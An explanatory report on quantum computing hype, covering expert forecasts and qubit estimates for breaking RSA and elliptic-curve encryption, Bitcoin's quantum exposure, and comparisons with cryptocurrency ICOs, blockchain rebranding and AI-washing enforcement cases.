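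The range comes from the way the survey records answers. For *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, Mosca and Piani (2024) asked researchers how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit number in less than 24 hours. Respondents chose one of seven bands. The middle one, "about 50%", covers 30% to 70%. Mosca and Piani then averaged the bottoms of the chosen bands to get the low figure and the tops to get the high one. The gap between 28% and 49% therefore reflects the width of the bands and is a poor measure of how far the researchers disagree.

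They disagree a great deal. From the counts in Ivezic's (2026) review of the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, the answers for a machine within 10 years divide almost evenly:

| Chance of a code-breaking machine within 10 years | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 7 |
| 5–30% | 6 |
| About 50% | 7 |
| Over 70% | 6 |

The researchers agree more about longer periods. Asked about the next 20 years, 92% put the odds at about 50% or higher, and nearly half chose the top band, over 99%. In the 2024 edition, one respondent put the odds within 10 years at "near-zero" but added that progress might suddenly accelerate. Another would not go above 50% for any period because researchers might discover an obstacle nobody has noticed yet.

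The high figure for 10 years has risen in each recent edition. It was 27% in 2022 and 31% in 2023, according to Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (2024), then 34% in 2024 and 49% in the latest. The 2024 report gives the low figure as 19%. Ivezic gives it as 14%, which would mean that it had doubled a year later.

Some of this rise is automatic, because each edition looks a year further ahead and the chance should go up a little even if nobody changes their mind. Mosca and Piani found in 2024 that answers about the same calendar year were broadly consistent between editions. The later end date could explain the small rises between 2022 and 2024, but the latest jump of 15 points is too large for that.

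The group of respondents also shrank, from 37 in 2023 to 32 and then 26. If six people who had answered "under 5%" had dropped out between the last two editions and nothing else had changed, the high figure would have risen from 34% to about 41%. So up to half the jump could come from who replied. Some real change of opinion is likely too, because the respondents pointed to recent advances in error correction and to a new estimate of the machine's size.

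The sample is also limited, since none of the 26 works in China and few work for the companies building the largest machines. EvolutionQ sells products that protect against quantum attack, as the reports disclose, and Ivezic runs a quantum-security consultancy. However, the question has stayed the same in every edition, and many of the individual answers do not help to sell anything.

### How many qubits would it take?

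Published estimates of how many physical qubits are needed to break RSA have fallen for more than a decade. A 2009 estimate was 6.5 billion and one from early 2019 was 170 million, though their assumptions about the hardware differed. Then Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, lowered the figure to 20 million. They assumed superconducting qubits in a flat grid, each connected only to its neighbours, with one operation in a thousand failing.

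Six years later Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, cut the estimate to under a million physical qubits with the same hardware assumptions. The 2019 design needed about 6,200 logical qubits because it held several 2,048-bit numbers in quantum memory at once. The 2025 design needs about 1,400. It builds on a method by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher that replaces each huge number with its remainders after division by thousands of small primes. The quantum computer handles a few remainders at a time and adds up the results approximately, keeping only the leading digits.

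Most of those 1,400 sit idle at any moment, so Gidney packed them more tightly:

- 1,280 idle logical qubits take 430 physical ones each, or 550,400.
- 131 active logical qubits take 1,352 each, or 177,112.
- The area that performs the costly Toffoli gates takes 170,352.

The total is 897,864, which Gidney rounded up to a million.

He saved qubits by making the calculation longer. It went from about 8 hours to 5 days, so the product of qubits and days fell only from 5.9 million to about 4.5 million. Needing 20 times fewer qubits makes the machine much easier to build, but it doesn't make breaking RSA 20 times easier. In November 2026, *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* reduced the total work. Using Gidney's model, it estimates 2.66 days with a million qubits, or 16.2 hours with 3.18 million.

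These times matter because the expert survey's question is about factoring within 24 hours. Gidney's million-qubit machine would be too slow to meet that condition, though a wait of several days would probably matter little to an attacker. In his hardware model, the estimated size of a machine that could meet it has fallen from 20 million qubits to about 3 million.

Gidney wrote that he could see no way to cut the number of qubits tenfold again without changing his assumptions. The much smaller estimates of 2026 use different assumptions. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, discuss a design called Pinnacle that would need fewer than 100,000 qubits. Each qubit would have to connect to ten others, some far away, and nobody has built a superconducting chip like that. They consider a larger machine with simpler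 wiring more feasible. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates 22,593 qubits by using cat qubits, whose hardware suppresses one of the two main kinds of error. The estimate comes from Alice & Bob, a French company that builds cat qubits.

Cain and colleagues, most of whom work at the start-up Oratomic, studied quantum computers built from neutral atoms, which lasers can move so that any two can interact. Their paper's title mentions 10,000 qubits, but the smallest designs are very slow. The fastest design for breaking elliptic-curve encryption uses about 26,000 atoms and takes 10 days, while the slowest take about a hundred times longer, or nearly three years. Arqit, which sells encryption and would benefit from an alarming estimate, advised its readers to treat this one as "directional".

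Babbush and colleagues, mainly from Google, made the other large reduction of 2026, estimating that a superconducting machine with fewer than 500,000 qubits could break 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption in about 20 minutes. Elliptic-curve encryption is easier to break than RSA because its keys are shorter. The attack needs at most 90 million Toffoli gates, compared with 6.5 billion in Gidney's design for RSA. Shaw, an industry analyst, therefore argues that years of concentrating on RSA have made the threat look further away than it is.

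Google's team withheld the circuits for fear of helping attackers and instead released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that circuits of the stated size exist without seeing them. Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* that in June an independent group published a design that needs comparable resources, so outsiders no longer have to rely on the proof.

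| Estimate | Encryption | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | 5 days | Same |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 3.18 million | 16 hours | Same |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Superconducting, with long-range links |
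| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3 days | Cat qubits |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | Neutral atoms |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256-bit | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Superconducting grid |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256-bit | 26,000 | 10 days | Neutral atoms |

Today's quantum computers are far too small to break elliptic-curve cryptography. Neutral-atom researchers have run error-corrected operations on up to about 500 qubits, roughly a fiftieth of the 26,000 that the fastest neutral-atom design requires. They have also trapped more than 6,000 atoms at once, but without computing on them. Superconducting designs need about a thousand times more qubits than current chips have.

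### Were the experts too cautious?

Researchers overestimated how large a quantum computer would have to be to break codes. Each published figure was the number of qubits needed by the best method known at the time, and later methods needed fewer, but many readers treated 20 million qubits as a fixed requirement. Anyone who in 2022 expected code-breaking to need many millions of qubits would have underestimated the risk.

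It is too early to say the same of their dates. In the 2022 survey, the high estimate of the chance of a code-breaking machine within five years was 6%. That period ends in 2027, and nobody has publicly shown a machine close to the required size, so such low odds look reasonable. The respondents' caution varied between surveys. Ivezic notes that the 2019 to 2021 editions gave higher odds for the mid-2030s than the 2022 and 2023 editions. Mosca and Piani attribute the drop partly to tighter funding during the pandemic.

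The latest survey may already be too cautious, because the researchers answered it before the Google, Oratomic and Pinnacle estimates came out. That would fit Aaronson's report that hardware experts expect a machine around 2029. Aaronson has spent years criticizing exaggerated claims about quantum computing, so his warning is more persuasive than the same date from a company selling protection. But the 2029 date comes from people who build the machines, and IBM's missed targets show that builders can be too optimistic.

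### Mosca's rule

A company can decide whether to act without knowing exactly when a code-breaking quantum computer will arrive. Mosca proposed adding the time the data must stay secret to the time needed to replace the encryption. If the total is longer than the time until such a machine arrives, some data will be exposed, because attackers can copy encrypted messages today and store them until a machine can read them. This tactic is known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

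Suppose a bank's data must stay secret for 10 years, the bank takes 5 years to replace its encryption, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 12 years. Messages sent today are safe, because they only need to stay secret until year 10. The last message sent under the old encryption, in year 5, must stay secret until year 15, but an attacker who stored it could read it from year 12, 3 years too early. Messages sent under the old encryption after year 2 are exposed, so the bank would avoid the problem if it finished the replacement within 2 years.

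The third number is uncertain, so it makes sense to treat the result as a risk. If the first two numbers add up to 10 years, the chance of exposure is the survey's 28–49%. A hospital whose records must stay private for decades is almost certainly late already, while an online shop whose order details lose their value within months could wait longer.

The rule works differently for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. Attackers need the machine to forge a signature, so they gain nothing by storing data now. For most signatures, the time needed to replace them is what matters, and it can be long. Żarski and colleagues find that companies can already replace the encryption that sets up secure connections at little cost, but that signatures and devices with slow radio links are much harder.

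Even with a machine, an attacker could not read everything. At the illustrative price of $1,000 an hour used in *Quantum computers will not be that different*, breaking one RSA key would cost about $64,000 with the 2.66-day method, and breaking one elliptic-curve key would cost about $380. Most secure web connections use a fresh key each time, so an attacker would have to break them one by one, and breaking a million keys would take a single machine about 44 years. Early attackers would therefore pick their targets, probably government secrets, master keys and valuable cryptocurrency wallets rather than a typical customer's emails.

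### When a warning becomes a sales pitch

Shor's algorithm breaks only public-key encryption, such as RSA and elliptic curves, which computers use to agree on keys and sign messages. A quantum computer would therefore not make all encryption fail overnight, as the "cryptography killer" story claims. Most data is then encrypted with symmetric ciphers such as AES, where the best known quantum attack is Grover's search. Żarski and colleagues estimate that attacking AES-128 this way would take about 2⁶⁴ sequential evaluations of the cipher. At one microsecond each, which is very fast for a quantum computer, that would take 585,000 years, or 585 years with a million machines working together.

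News headlines have also left out important conditions. *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days* (Farkas, 2026) reported on Alice & Bob's estimate. The three days are how long the calculation would take on a machine that nobody has built, but a hurried reader could mistake them for a forecast. A week earlier, Ivezic (2026) had predicted in *Alice & Bob* what headlines would get wrong about the estimate.

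The News International's *What is Q-day?* (2026) misreported Google's and IBM's plans for error-corrected computers as plans to deploy machines within four years that could break banking encryption. IBM's target for 2029 is 200 logical qubits, about a sixth of what Google's researchers think an elliptic-curve attack needs.

The expert survey's findings changed in a similar way when they were reported. Yellow's *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years* gave the full range of 28% to 49% in the article, but its headline used only the higher figure and replaced RSA-2048 with Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves. Leaving out the lower figure exaggerated the danger, but naming Bitcoin may have understated it, since elliptic curves should be easier for a quantum computer to break.

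Security companies have the clearest reason to exaggerate. Forecasts for the post-quantum cryptography market already range from $2.8 billion in 2030 to $20.5 billion in 2033, which Żarski and colleagues attribute to different definitions. The security firm Synergy Quantum said that stored data might become readable as soon as 2028, according to The Manufacturing Frontier's *Synergy Quantum warns that $12.4 trillion in global digital assets at risk*. In the 2024 survey, 29 of 32 researchers put the chance of a code-breaking machine within five years below 30%, and 18 of them put it below 1%. Synergy Quantum's $12.4 trillion figure, like a consultancy's "value at stake", counts everything that might be exposed, but a company needs to know how much it is likely to lose.

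IBM, which sells both quantum computers and protection from them, published Caballar's *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?* (2026). It argues that data stolen now will become readable later, so the harm has already started. That is correct for data that must stay secret for a long time, but the headline announces the arrival of a code-breaking machine, which has not happened. HSBC is more restrained about encryption than it was about its bond trial. It tells other companies that the time to prepare "is real, but it is narrowing", and describes how it chooses which systems to deal with first.

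Alarm has not led to much action. In Entrust's survey, more than half of the US practitioners expected a code-breaking machine within five years, yet only 40% of US organisations were preparing for one, slightly fewer than the year before. DigiCert's *The Quantum Execution Gap* (2026), from a company that sells digital certificates, found that only 7% of organisations had deployed quantum-safe certificates on a meaningful scale. Both companies would profit if more organisations prepared, but the delay is still a problem given official deadlines. According to Entrust, the British deadlines are 2028 for a full plan, 2031 for critical systems and 2035 for everything. The European Union wants high-risk uses converted by 2030.

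Salespeople sometimes present such deadlines as predictions. QuSecure (2026), another security company, cites 2029 milestones from Google, Cloudflare and India as a reason for urgency. Google's date is a target for changing its own systems, and an organisation can sensibly finish such a change years before it expects an attack. Gidney supports retiring vulnerable encryption after 2030, although he doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by then, because he prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

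Moving quickly is also risky because the new methods have had less testing. HAWK, a candidate for a US signature standard, passed two rounds of evaluation, but its designers withdrew it in July 2026 after researchers found a better attack using ordinary computers. Membrey (2026), in *AI and encryption*, therefore advises companies to switch now but not to rely on new encryption alone. Many systems already combine an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both.

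Membrey's headline in Fortune on 4 December was that Anthropic had "just made Q-Day feel a lot closer". The next day Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the new US post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to finish their own switch to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Such weaknesses can shorten the third number in Mosca's rule without bringing a quantum computer any closer, because the rule depends on when an attacker can read the data, by any kind of machine.

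## How close is the parallel with cryptocurrency?

Bitcoin fell to $40,907 early on 5 December 2026, a few hours before Anthropic and OpenAI published their statement about weak encryption. That was about half its price on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). Many sellers feared that somebody would soon break the mathematics that protects their coins. Security firms had been saying for years that quantum computers would do this. Encryption therefore links the two fields directly, but people who compare them usually mean that investors in both pay a lot for promises.

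### What the buyer gets

A cryptocurrency is a set of entries in a blockchain, which many computers copy and check so that no single company controls it. In an initial coin offering (ICO), a team published a plan called a white paper, created units called tokens and sold them to the public. Most of these sales took place in 2017 and 2018. The largest, by the company Block.one, raised about $4.1 billion over a year. Block.one stated in the terms of sale that the tokens had no rights, uses or purpose.

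Someone who buys shares in IonQ owns part of a business with staff, patents, machines and audited accounts. This differs from buying cryptocurrency, but the difference is smaller when the shares trade at 103 times sales, because most of the price is a bet on machines that do not exist yet.

Anyone with an internet connection could buy crypto tokens at any hour, and many sellers ignored the rules that protect investors. In July 2017 the SEC, the US securities regulator, warned that tokens could count as securities, which sellers must register. It later fined Block.one $24 million for not registering, about 0.6% of what the company had raised. By contrast, private quantum start-ups sell shares mainly to professional investors, and listed ones have to publish their accounts. SPAC mergers made the two markets more alike by letting the public buy shares in quantum companies with hardly any revenue.

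### How promoters earn their money

ICO teams usually kept some of the tokens. A team that created a billion tokens, sold 200 million at 10 cents and kept 300 million would raise $20 million and hold tokens worth another $30 million at that price. It could sell its own tokens as soon as trading began, before it had built anything. Some teams also paid celebrities. In 2018 the SEC charged the boxer Floyd Mayweather and the music producer DJ Khaled with hiding payments for promoting ICOs. The payments included $100,000 to Mayweather and $50,000 to Khaled from Centra Tech, whose founders later went to prison for fraud.

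Like token promoters, executives of quantum companies gain when the price rises, but US rules make them report their share sales within days. Consultants and conference organisers earn fees from clients interested in quantum computing. Those fees do not depend on any price, whereas a token promoter had to find a buyer before the price fell.

Fraud was also far more common among initial coin offerings (ICOs). In 2018 Satis Group classed about 80% of the previous year's ICOs as scams, though they had taken only about 11% of the money. Satis advised companies on ICOs, so it had a reason to separate its clients from the rest. Nobody has published a similar count for quantum companies, but starting a quantum company normally takes physicists and laboratory equipment, while an ICO needed little more than a website.

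### What a fashionable name is worth

Companies can also profit from a boom by using its vocabulary to describe an existing business. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 companies that took internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than market movements would explain. Companies with little internet business gained about as much as those with a lot. Rau later wrote that in hot markets investors "buy firms that have even a vague connection to the hot industry".

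The blockchain boom gave researchers a second test. Stephanie Cheng and three other accounting researchers searched the forms on which US-listed companies report important events. They found 736 forms from 224 companies that mentioned blockchain, Bitcoin or cryptocurrency, and had enough data to study 82 of the companies. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Riding the Mania of Blockchain* (2019), separates companies with a record in the technology from "speculative" ones with only vague plans. *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation* (Autore, Clarke and Jiang, 2021) studies companies that invested in blockchain, and *I am a blockchain too* covers 713 announcements worldwide.

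| Study | Event | First abnormal return | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | Internet-style name | About 74% over ten days | No reversal found |
| Cheng and colleagues | First filing that mentions blockchain | Positive for speculative companies, negligible for the others | Mostly reversed within 30 days |
| Autore and colleagues | Investment in blockchain | About 13% | Reversals over three months |
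| *I am a blockchain too* | Blockchain announcement | About 5% on the day | – |

Speculative companies accounted for most of the surge in filings after January 2017 and made up 77% of the companies filing. In the journal version, *Riding the blockchain mania* (2019), Cheng and colleagues report that the initial seven-day reaction was stronger when Bitcoin was doing well. *I am a blockchain too* also links the gains to Bitcoin's performance and finds larger gains for speculative announcements.

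The studies disagree about whether the gains last. Cooper and colleagues found no reversal, but their dot-com sample ends in July 1999, about eight months before technology shares crashed, so this may be because the boom was still running. Cheng and colleagues followed companies into 2018, when Bitcoin was falling. Rau and others later found that shares also rose when companies dropped their internet names after the crash, which suggests that the original gains did not reflect a careful judgement about the internet.

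The best-known case from the blockchain boom is Long Island Iced Tea, a small drinks company whose share price nearly tripled in a day in December 2017 after it announced that it would change its name to Long Blockchain. It planned to buy machines for mining Bitcoin but never got a blockchain business running. Nasdaq delisted its shares the next year, and in 2021 the SEC revoked their registration and charged three men with insider trading around the announcement.

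Quantum Computing Inc. has a similar past. In 2018 new owners took control of Innovative Beverage Group Holdings, a listed shell company that had once sold a relaxation drink, and renamed it. Using a shell let them skip an ordinary public offering, much as a SPAC would have. But the company bought a photonics firm in 2022 and now makes optical devices, so its past as a drinks company is little guide to its technology.

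The name may still help its share price, which rose in May 2026 on news of government awards to other companies. A one-day rise in one stock is much weaker evidence than an average over 82 companies. Researchers could apply Cheng and colleagues' method to quantum announcements, sorting companies by whether they had a machine, an algorithm or only a plan, and checking their share prices a month later.

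### What happened to the corporate pilots

Large companies also ran blockchain pilots, many with partners that now promote quantum computing. IBM and Maersk closed their cargo platform, TradeLens, after it failed to win the industry-wide cooperation it needed. We.trade, a trade-finance network whose shareholders included IBM and HSBC, went into liquidation in 2022. So did B3i, which insurers had set up to share contracts.

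The most expensive failure was at the Australian stock exchange, ASX. In 2017 it chose blockchain technology to replace the system that records who owns which shares. Five years later it stopped the project and wrote off about A$250 million. It then picked a more conventional product from Tata Consultancy Services.

These projects also had a classical baseline, in effect, which was an ordinary database run by someone all the users trust. A blockchain is worth its extra cost only if no such operator exists, and ASX already was one. TradeLens had a stronger case for a blockchain, since shipping companies had reason to distrust a platform part-owned by a rival, but they also had reason to stay away from it.

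Some projects survived, including JPMorgan's blockchain payment network, which has handled more than a trillion dollars. But because one bank controls it, the network lacks much of what makes a blockchain different from a database.

Quantum pilots are failing or stalling because the hardware is too weak or because nobody knows of a worthwhile speedup for the task. Better machines could fix the hardware problem, and a bank could use one without its competitors' cooperation. TradeLens, by contrast, had working software, and a faster computer would not have persuaded more shipping companies to join. Quantum pilots also cost less to abandon. Most are small experiments run alongside a company's normal systems, whereas ASX had planned to replace the system its market depended on.

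### What would prove a claim false?

The main difference between the two kinds of hype is that a token's price can rise on belief alone. Suppose a million people decide that a token with no use except resale will be worth $10, and buy it at up to that price. It is then worth $10 for as long as they keep believing this, and no experiment could show that they are wrong about the price.

Belief does not change what a quantum computer can do. If a company announces that its machine beat every known classical method, other researchers can run a better classical method, as Manabe and colleagues did within weeks of IBM's announcement in July 2026. Theorists can also rule out some claims before anyone builds a machine, because they have proved limits on what any quantum algorithm can do, such as the square-root limit on search.

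The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Many claims about cryptocurrencies can be checked, since anyone can read a public blockchain and test its speed. But few people examined the technology closely. Feng, Li and colleagues did so for coin offerings, and they note that earlier studies had judged projects by factors such as disclosures and management teams. In quantum computing, nobody can test a forecast of "value at stake" in 2035 or a bank's result on private data. The check works for specific technical claims published in enough detail, which many business claims are not.

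A quantum company's share price can rise for years on belief, as a token's can, and the company can use the high price to raise money. Eventually, though, it has to sell something that works or keep finding new investors. Bitcoin needs no such product and has lasted since 2009.

### Does the check restrain investors?

So far, public technical evidence appears to have done little to restrain press coverage and share prices from day to day. Most press coverage of HSBC's bond trial left out the noise-free simulation, and quantum shares sank when Jensen Huang suggested that very useful quantum computers were about 20 years away, although his reasoning was already public.

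On Friday 4 December 2026 Martin Shkreli, who had organised the conference call on quantum hype, posted a rumour that OpenAI had told US intelligence agencies of a proof that P = BQP. That would mean ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can. Quantum computers would then have no exponential speedup over ordinary ones, and the strongest reason to buy them would disappear. Shares in IonQ, Rigetti and D-Wave each fell by more than 10% after the post, according to Inquisitr.

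Shkreli gave no source or proof. That evening the OpenAI scientist Dan Roberts wrote, "Can confirm we do not have this result." Investors had responded in the right direction to a claim about the classical baseline, but before anyone had checked it. Published simulations that do match a quantum result are harder to follow than a social media post, which may be why most shareholders miss the ones that specialists notice.

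### Bitcoin's exposure to quantum computers

A Bitcoin owner signs payments with a private key, which is a secret number. Elliptic-curve mathematics turns the private key into a public key. A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to recover the private key from the public key, and whoever has the private key can spend the coins.

Most modern Bitcoin addresses show only a hash, or scrambled summary, of the public key. Quantum computers have no attack on hashes as strong as their attack on public keys. Spending from an address reveals its key, so coins left in a reused address are exposed. Some address types, including the earliest, show the key from the start. Geoff Kendrick, who leads digital asset research at the bank Standard Chartered, estimates that about 2 million coins are in self-managed wallets with exposed keys, according to 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), a Chinese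 report based on the crypto news site CoinDesk. At $44,600 each, they would be worth about $89 billion.

An attacker could also try to steal other coins during a payment, which reveals the public key before the network adds the payment to the ledger. The network adds payments about every 10 minutes on average, but the gaps vary at random. The machine in Google's estimate would take 18 to 23 minutes if it started from nothing, and only about 10–17% of gaps last that long, so it would usually be too late. The neutral-atom design that takes 10 days would be too slow to attack payments, but it could work through the exposed wallets one by one.

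Bitcoin can move to post-quantum signatures, but nobody has the authority to order the change. Its last upgrade took three years and was completed five years ago. Even a perfect upgrade would not protect coins whose owners have died or lost their keys, because only the owner can move them. The network would have to freeze those coins or leave them open to theft by someone with a quantum computer. Michael Saylor said he expects the network to phase out vulnerable signatures, which would "harden the network and reinforce its scarcity", but his company, Strategy, owns a huge amount of Bitcoin, so he has an obvious interest in presenting the problem as good news.

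### A code-breaking scare without a quantum computer

Researchers testing AI models found the weaknesses that caused alarm in December, and no quantum computer was involved. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies said that the flaws had always existed, and they did not mention Bitcoin.

Bitcoin's price had started falling before the joint statement appeared. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and Bitcoin dropped by almost 14% the next day before recovering part of the loss, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). After the joint statement, which stressed that the public faced no immediate threat, Bitcoin rebounded from its low to $44,600.

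Encryption does not explain the whole fall, because about half of the month's loss came before the NSA's warning on 2 December. Bitcoin's low of $40,907 was about half its price on 4 November and a third below its high on 1 December, which implies prices of roughly $82,000 and $61,000 on those dates. Borrowing made the rest of the fall worse. A trader who has borrowed 90% of the money for a purchase loses all of their own stake if the price falls 10%, and exchanges sell such holdings automatically, which pushes the price down further. 凤凰网 reports $4.48 billion of forced closures in 24 hours, of which $3.66 billion were bets on rising prices.

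*Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, as saying that Bitcoin's price had become "a prediction market" on whether the upgrade would arrive before quantum computers do. That description is too generous, because nothing about quantum hardware had changed that week and traders did not know the nature of the flaws they were reacting to.

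Cryptocurrency executives were quick to offer reassurance. Cameron Winklevoss, a founder of the exchange Gemini, pointed out that Bitcoin does not use P-256, the elliptic curve people were worried about. This is true, but Bitcoin could still be at risk if the unpublished flaws turn out to provide a general method of attacking elliptic curves. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, said that there was no immediate threat. Government agencies said much the same, which is better evidence because they do not make their living from selling cryptocurrency.

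The episode does not prove the quantum alarmists right. Someone who told Bitcoin owners years ago to hurry because code-breaking machines were nearly ready gave useful advice, but the prediction behind it has still not come true. However, the NSA said that AI companies had described a significant threat to encryption "when combined with advances in quantum computing", so the flaws may also make a quantum attack easier.

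### Tokens sold as quantum-proof

Some traders moved their money into tokens whose makers advertise protection from quantum computers. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that over 24 hours NEAR rose nearly 10%, Zcash about 30% and the smaller Quantus nearly 40%. NEAR's makers say it is already quantum-safe, whereas Zcash's quantum-protected products were still in development. The text of Grigera Naón's *As Bitcoin stumbles, Zcash surges 27% as it accelerates a quantum-resistant upgrade* (2026) gives Zcash's 24-hour gain as only 13%, which shows how quickly such figures go out of date.

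These gains resemble the ones that followed blockchain announcements in 2017, except that post-quantum signatures solve a real problem, and a token that already has them needs no difficult upgrade. But "quantum-proof" means resistant to known quantum attacks, and a scheme that resists those can still be vulnerable to attack by an ordinary computer. One example is HAWK, a signature scheme that its designers withdrew in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used an AI model to find the attack that significantly weakened it. A buyer should ask which signature scheme a token uses, whether it protects every payment today, and how long cryptographers have tried to break it.

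### "Quantum AI" trading scams

Fraudsters use the word "quantum" without any technology behind it. In May 2024 Hong Kong's securities regulator warned the public about a scheme called Quantum AI, which claimed to use AI to trade cryptocurrencies. The regulator suspected the operators of using faked videos and pictures of Elon Musk to convince people that he had developed it. Earlier that year the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission had warned that AI cannot predict the future or sudden market changes, and that promises of high or guaranteed returns from trading programs are a sign of fraud.

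Such schemes are older than the quantum boom. BitConnect, which collapsed in January 2018, said a trading robot produced its investors' profits. Its website showed returns of about 1% a day, which would turn $1,000 into about $37,800 if compounded for a year. US prosecutors later called it a $2.4 billion fraud, and its leading American promoter admitted to earning at least $24 million from it.

Promoters of the newer schemes attribute impossible profits to quantum computing, as BitConnect attributed them to a trading robot, and victims cannot easily check either explanation. No known quantum algorithm predicts prices, but a guaranteed high return is enough reason to refuse, even for people who don't know that.

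## How close is the parallel with AI?

Scammers put "AI" next to "quantum" because many people have seen AI do things that once sounded impossible. That experience also shapes honest commentary. Löffler and colleagues counted 34 unprompted comparisons with AI in their interviews. Some interviewees used AI to suggest how far quantum technology might go, and others to show its limits. One ethicist called AI "truly a general purpose technology" and did not expect quantum technology to change private and working life in the same way, though it might lead to important scientific advances.

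### What the sales talk has in common

McKinsey used much the same method to value quantum computing and AI, and put both in the trillions of dollars. Consultants can also appeal more persuasively to the fear of missing out, because they can point to AI as a recent technology that many companies underestimated. Bobby K., a commenter on Aaronson's post about HSBC's bond trial, thought financial institutions wanted quantum computers to become the same "easy win" as language models, and wanted "to be in the lead this time". This is one anonymous opinion, but it fits the consultancies' advice to start early.

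AI's history is a weak argument for hurrying into quantum computing. A company that ignored chatbots in 2022 could buy access to better ones a year later for about $20–30 per employee per month. Latecomers lost some time in training staff and organising their data, but they did not need to have built anything. Companies already rent quantum computers through the cloud, so latecomers might catch up in a similar way.

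Investors pay high prices for both AI and quantum computing companies. In October 2025 they valued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at $500 billion, about 38 times its revenue of roughly $13 billion that year. A year later they valued IonQ at 103 times its revenue. Investors in both companies were betting on years of fast growth, but OpenAI's customers were already paying for a product they used every day.

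### False claims to use AI

"AI washing" means exaggerating or inventing a company's use of AI, much as "greenwashing" means exaggerating its care for the environment. Fortune (2024) reported the SEC's first two cases, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, began a wider campaign called Operation AI Comply. Its first targets included a seller of "AI Lawyer" services and companies that promised customers an income from AI-run online shops.

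| Company | Claim | What the authorities found or alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI could pick winning companies early | It lacked the AI abilities it advertised | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It lacked the AI abilities it advertised | $175,000 penalty |
| Kubient | Its AI detected fake views of online adverts | The chief executive fabricated results | Guilty plea, a year and a day in prison |
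| Nate | Its AI completed online purchases | Workers completed them by hand | Founder pleaded not guilty |
| Air AI | Small businesses would grow and earn more | Its claims about earnings and refunds were deceptive | $18 million judgment, of which $50,000 is payable |
| GenesisAI | Its revenue would reach up to $250 million by 2024 | The forecast had no reasonable basis | Founder to pay about $109,000 |

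The shopping app Nate promised to buy goods from any site in a single tap. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025) that its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI did the work. Prosecutors allege that the real automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines placed the orders. The law firm Quinn Emanuel adds in *The First Real Test* (2026) that he allegedly claimed a 93–97% success rate and prioritized investors' orders so that they went smoothly. This is the first such case to head for trial, so courts have not yet settled how far the law reaches.

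OpenAI released a software agent in January 2025 that could fill in online orders, so something like Nate's product now exists. If the allegations are true, Saniger still lied about what his app did at the time. Likewise, a quantum company could not excuse a false claim about today's machine by building a better one in 2030.

The GenesisAI case is closer to quantum hype because it concerned forecasts. The company raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 small investors for an online marketplace for AI products. In *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the SEC alleged that the marketplace was still in testing until 2022 and that its waiting list of customers did not exist. The SEC accused the company of negligence, which does not require an intent to deceive. The defendants settled without admitting the allegations. Missing a forecast is legal if the forecast had a reasonable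 basis. IonQ, for example, had machines and paying customers when it overestimated its 2025 revenue.

*"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the FTC started more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025, many of them over claims made to other businesses. The agency has also charged vendors that supplied misleading sales material for others to use. If it applied the same approach to quantum computing, a consultancy that gave its clients a misleading brochure could be liable, and so could the hardware maker that wrote it.

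Fleischaker also lists faults that an American advertising watchdog finds in AI marketing, including selling features before their release and measuring productivity by users' impressions. She warns that a claim in the present tense needs evidence that it is true now. Much quantum marketing moves between claims about what a machine does today, such as "optimises supply chains", and claims about the vendor's research, such as "we are working on supply chains".

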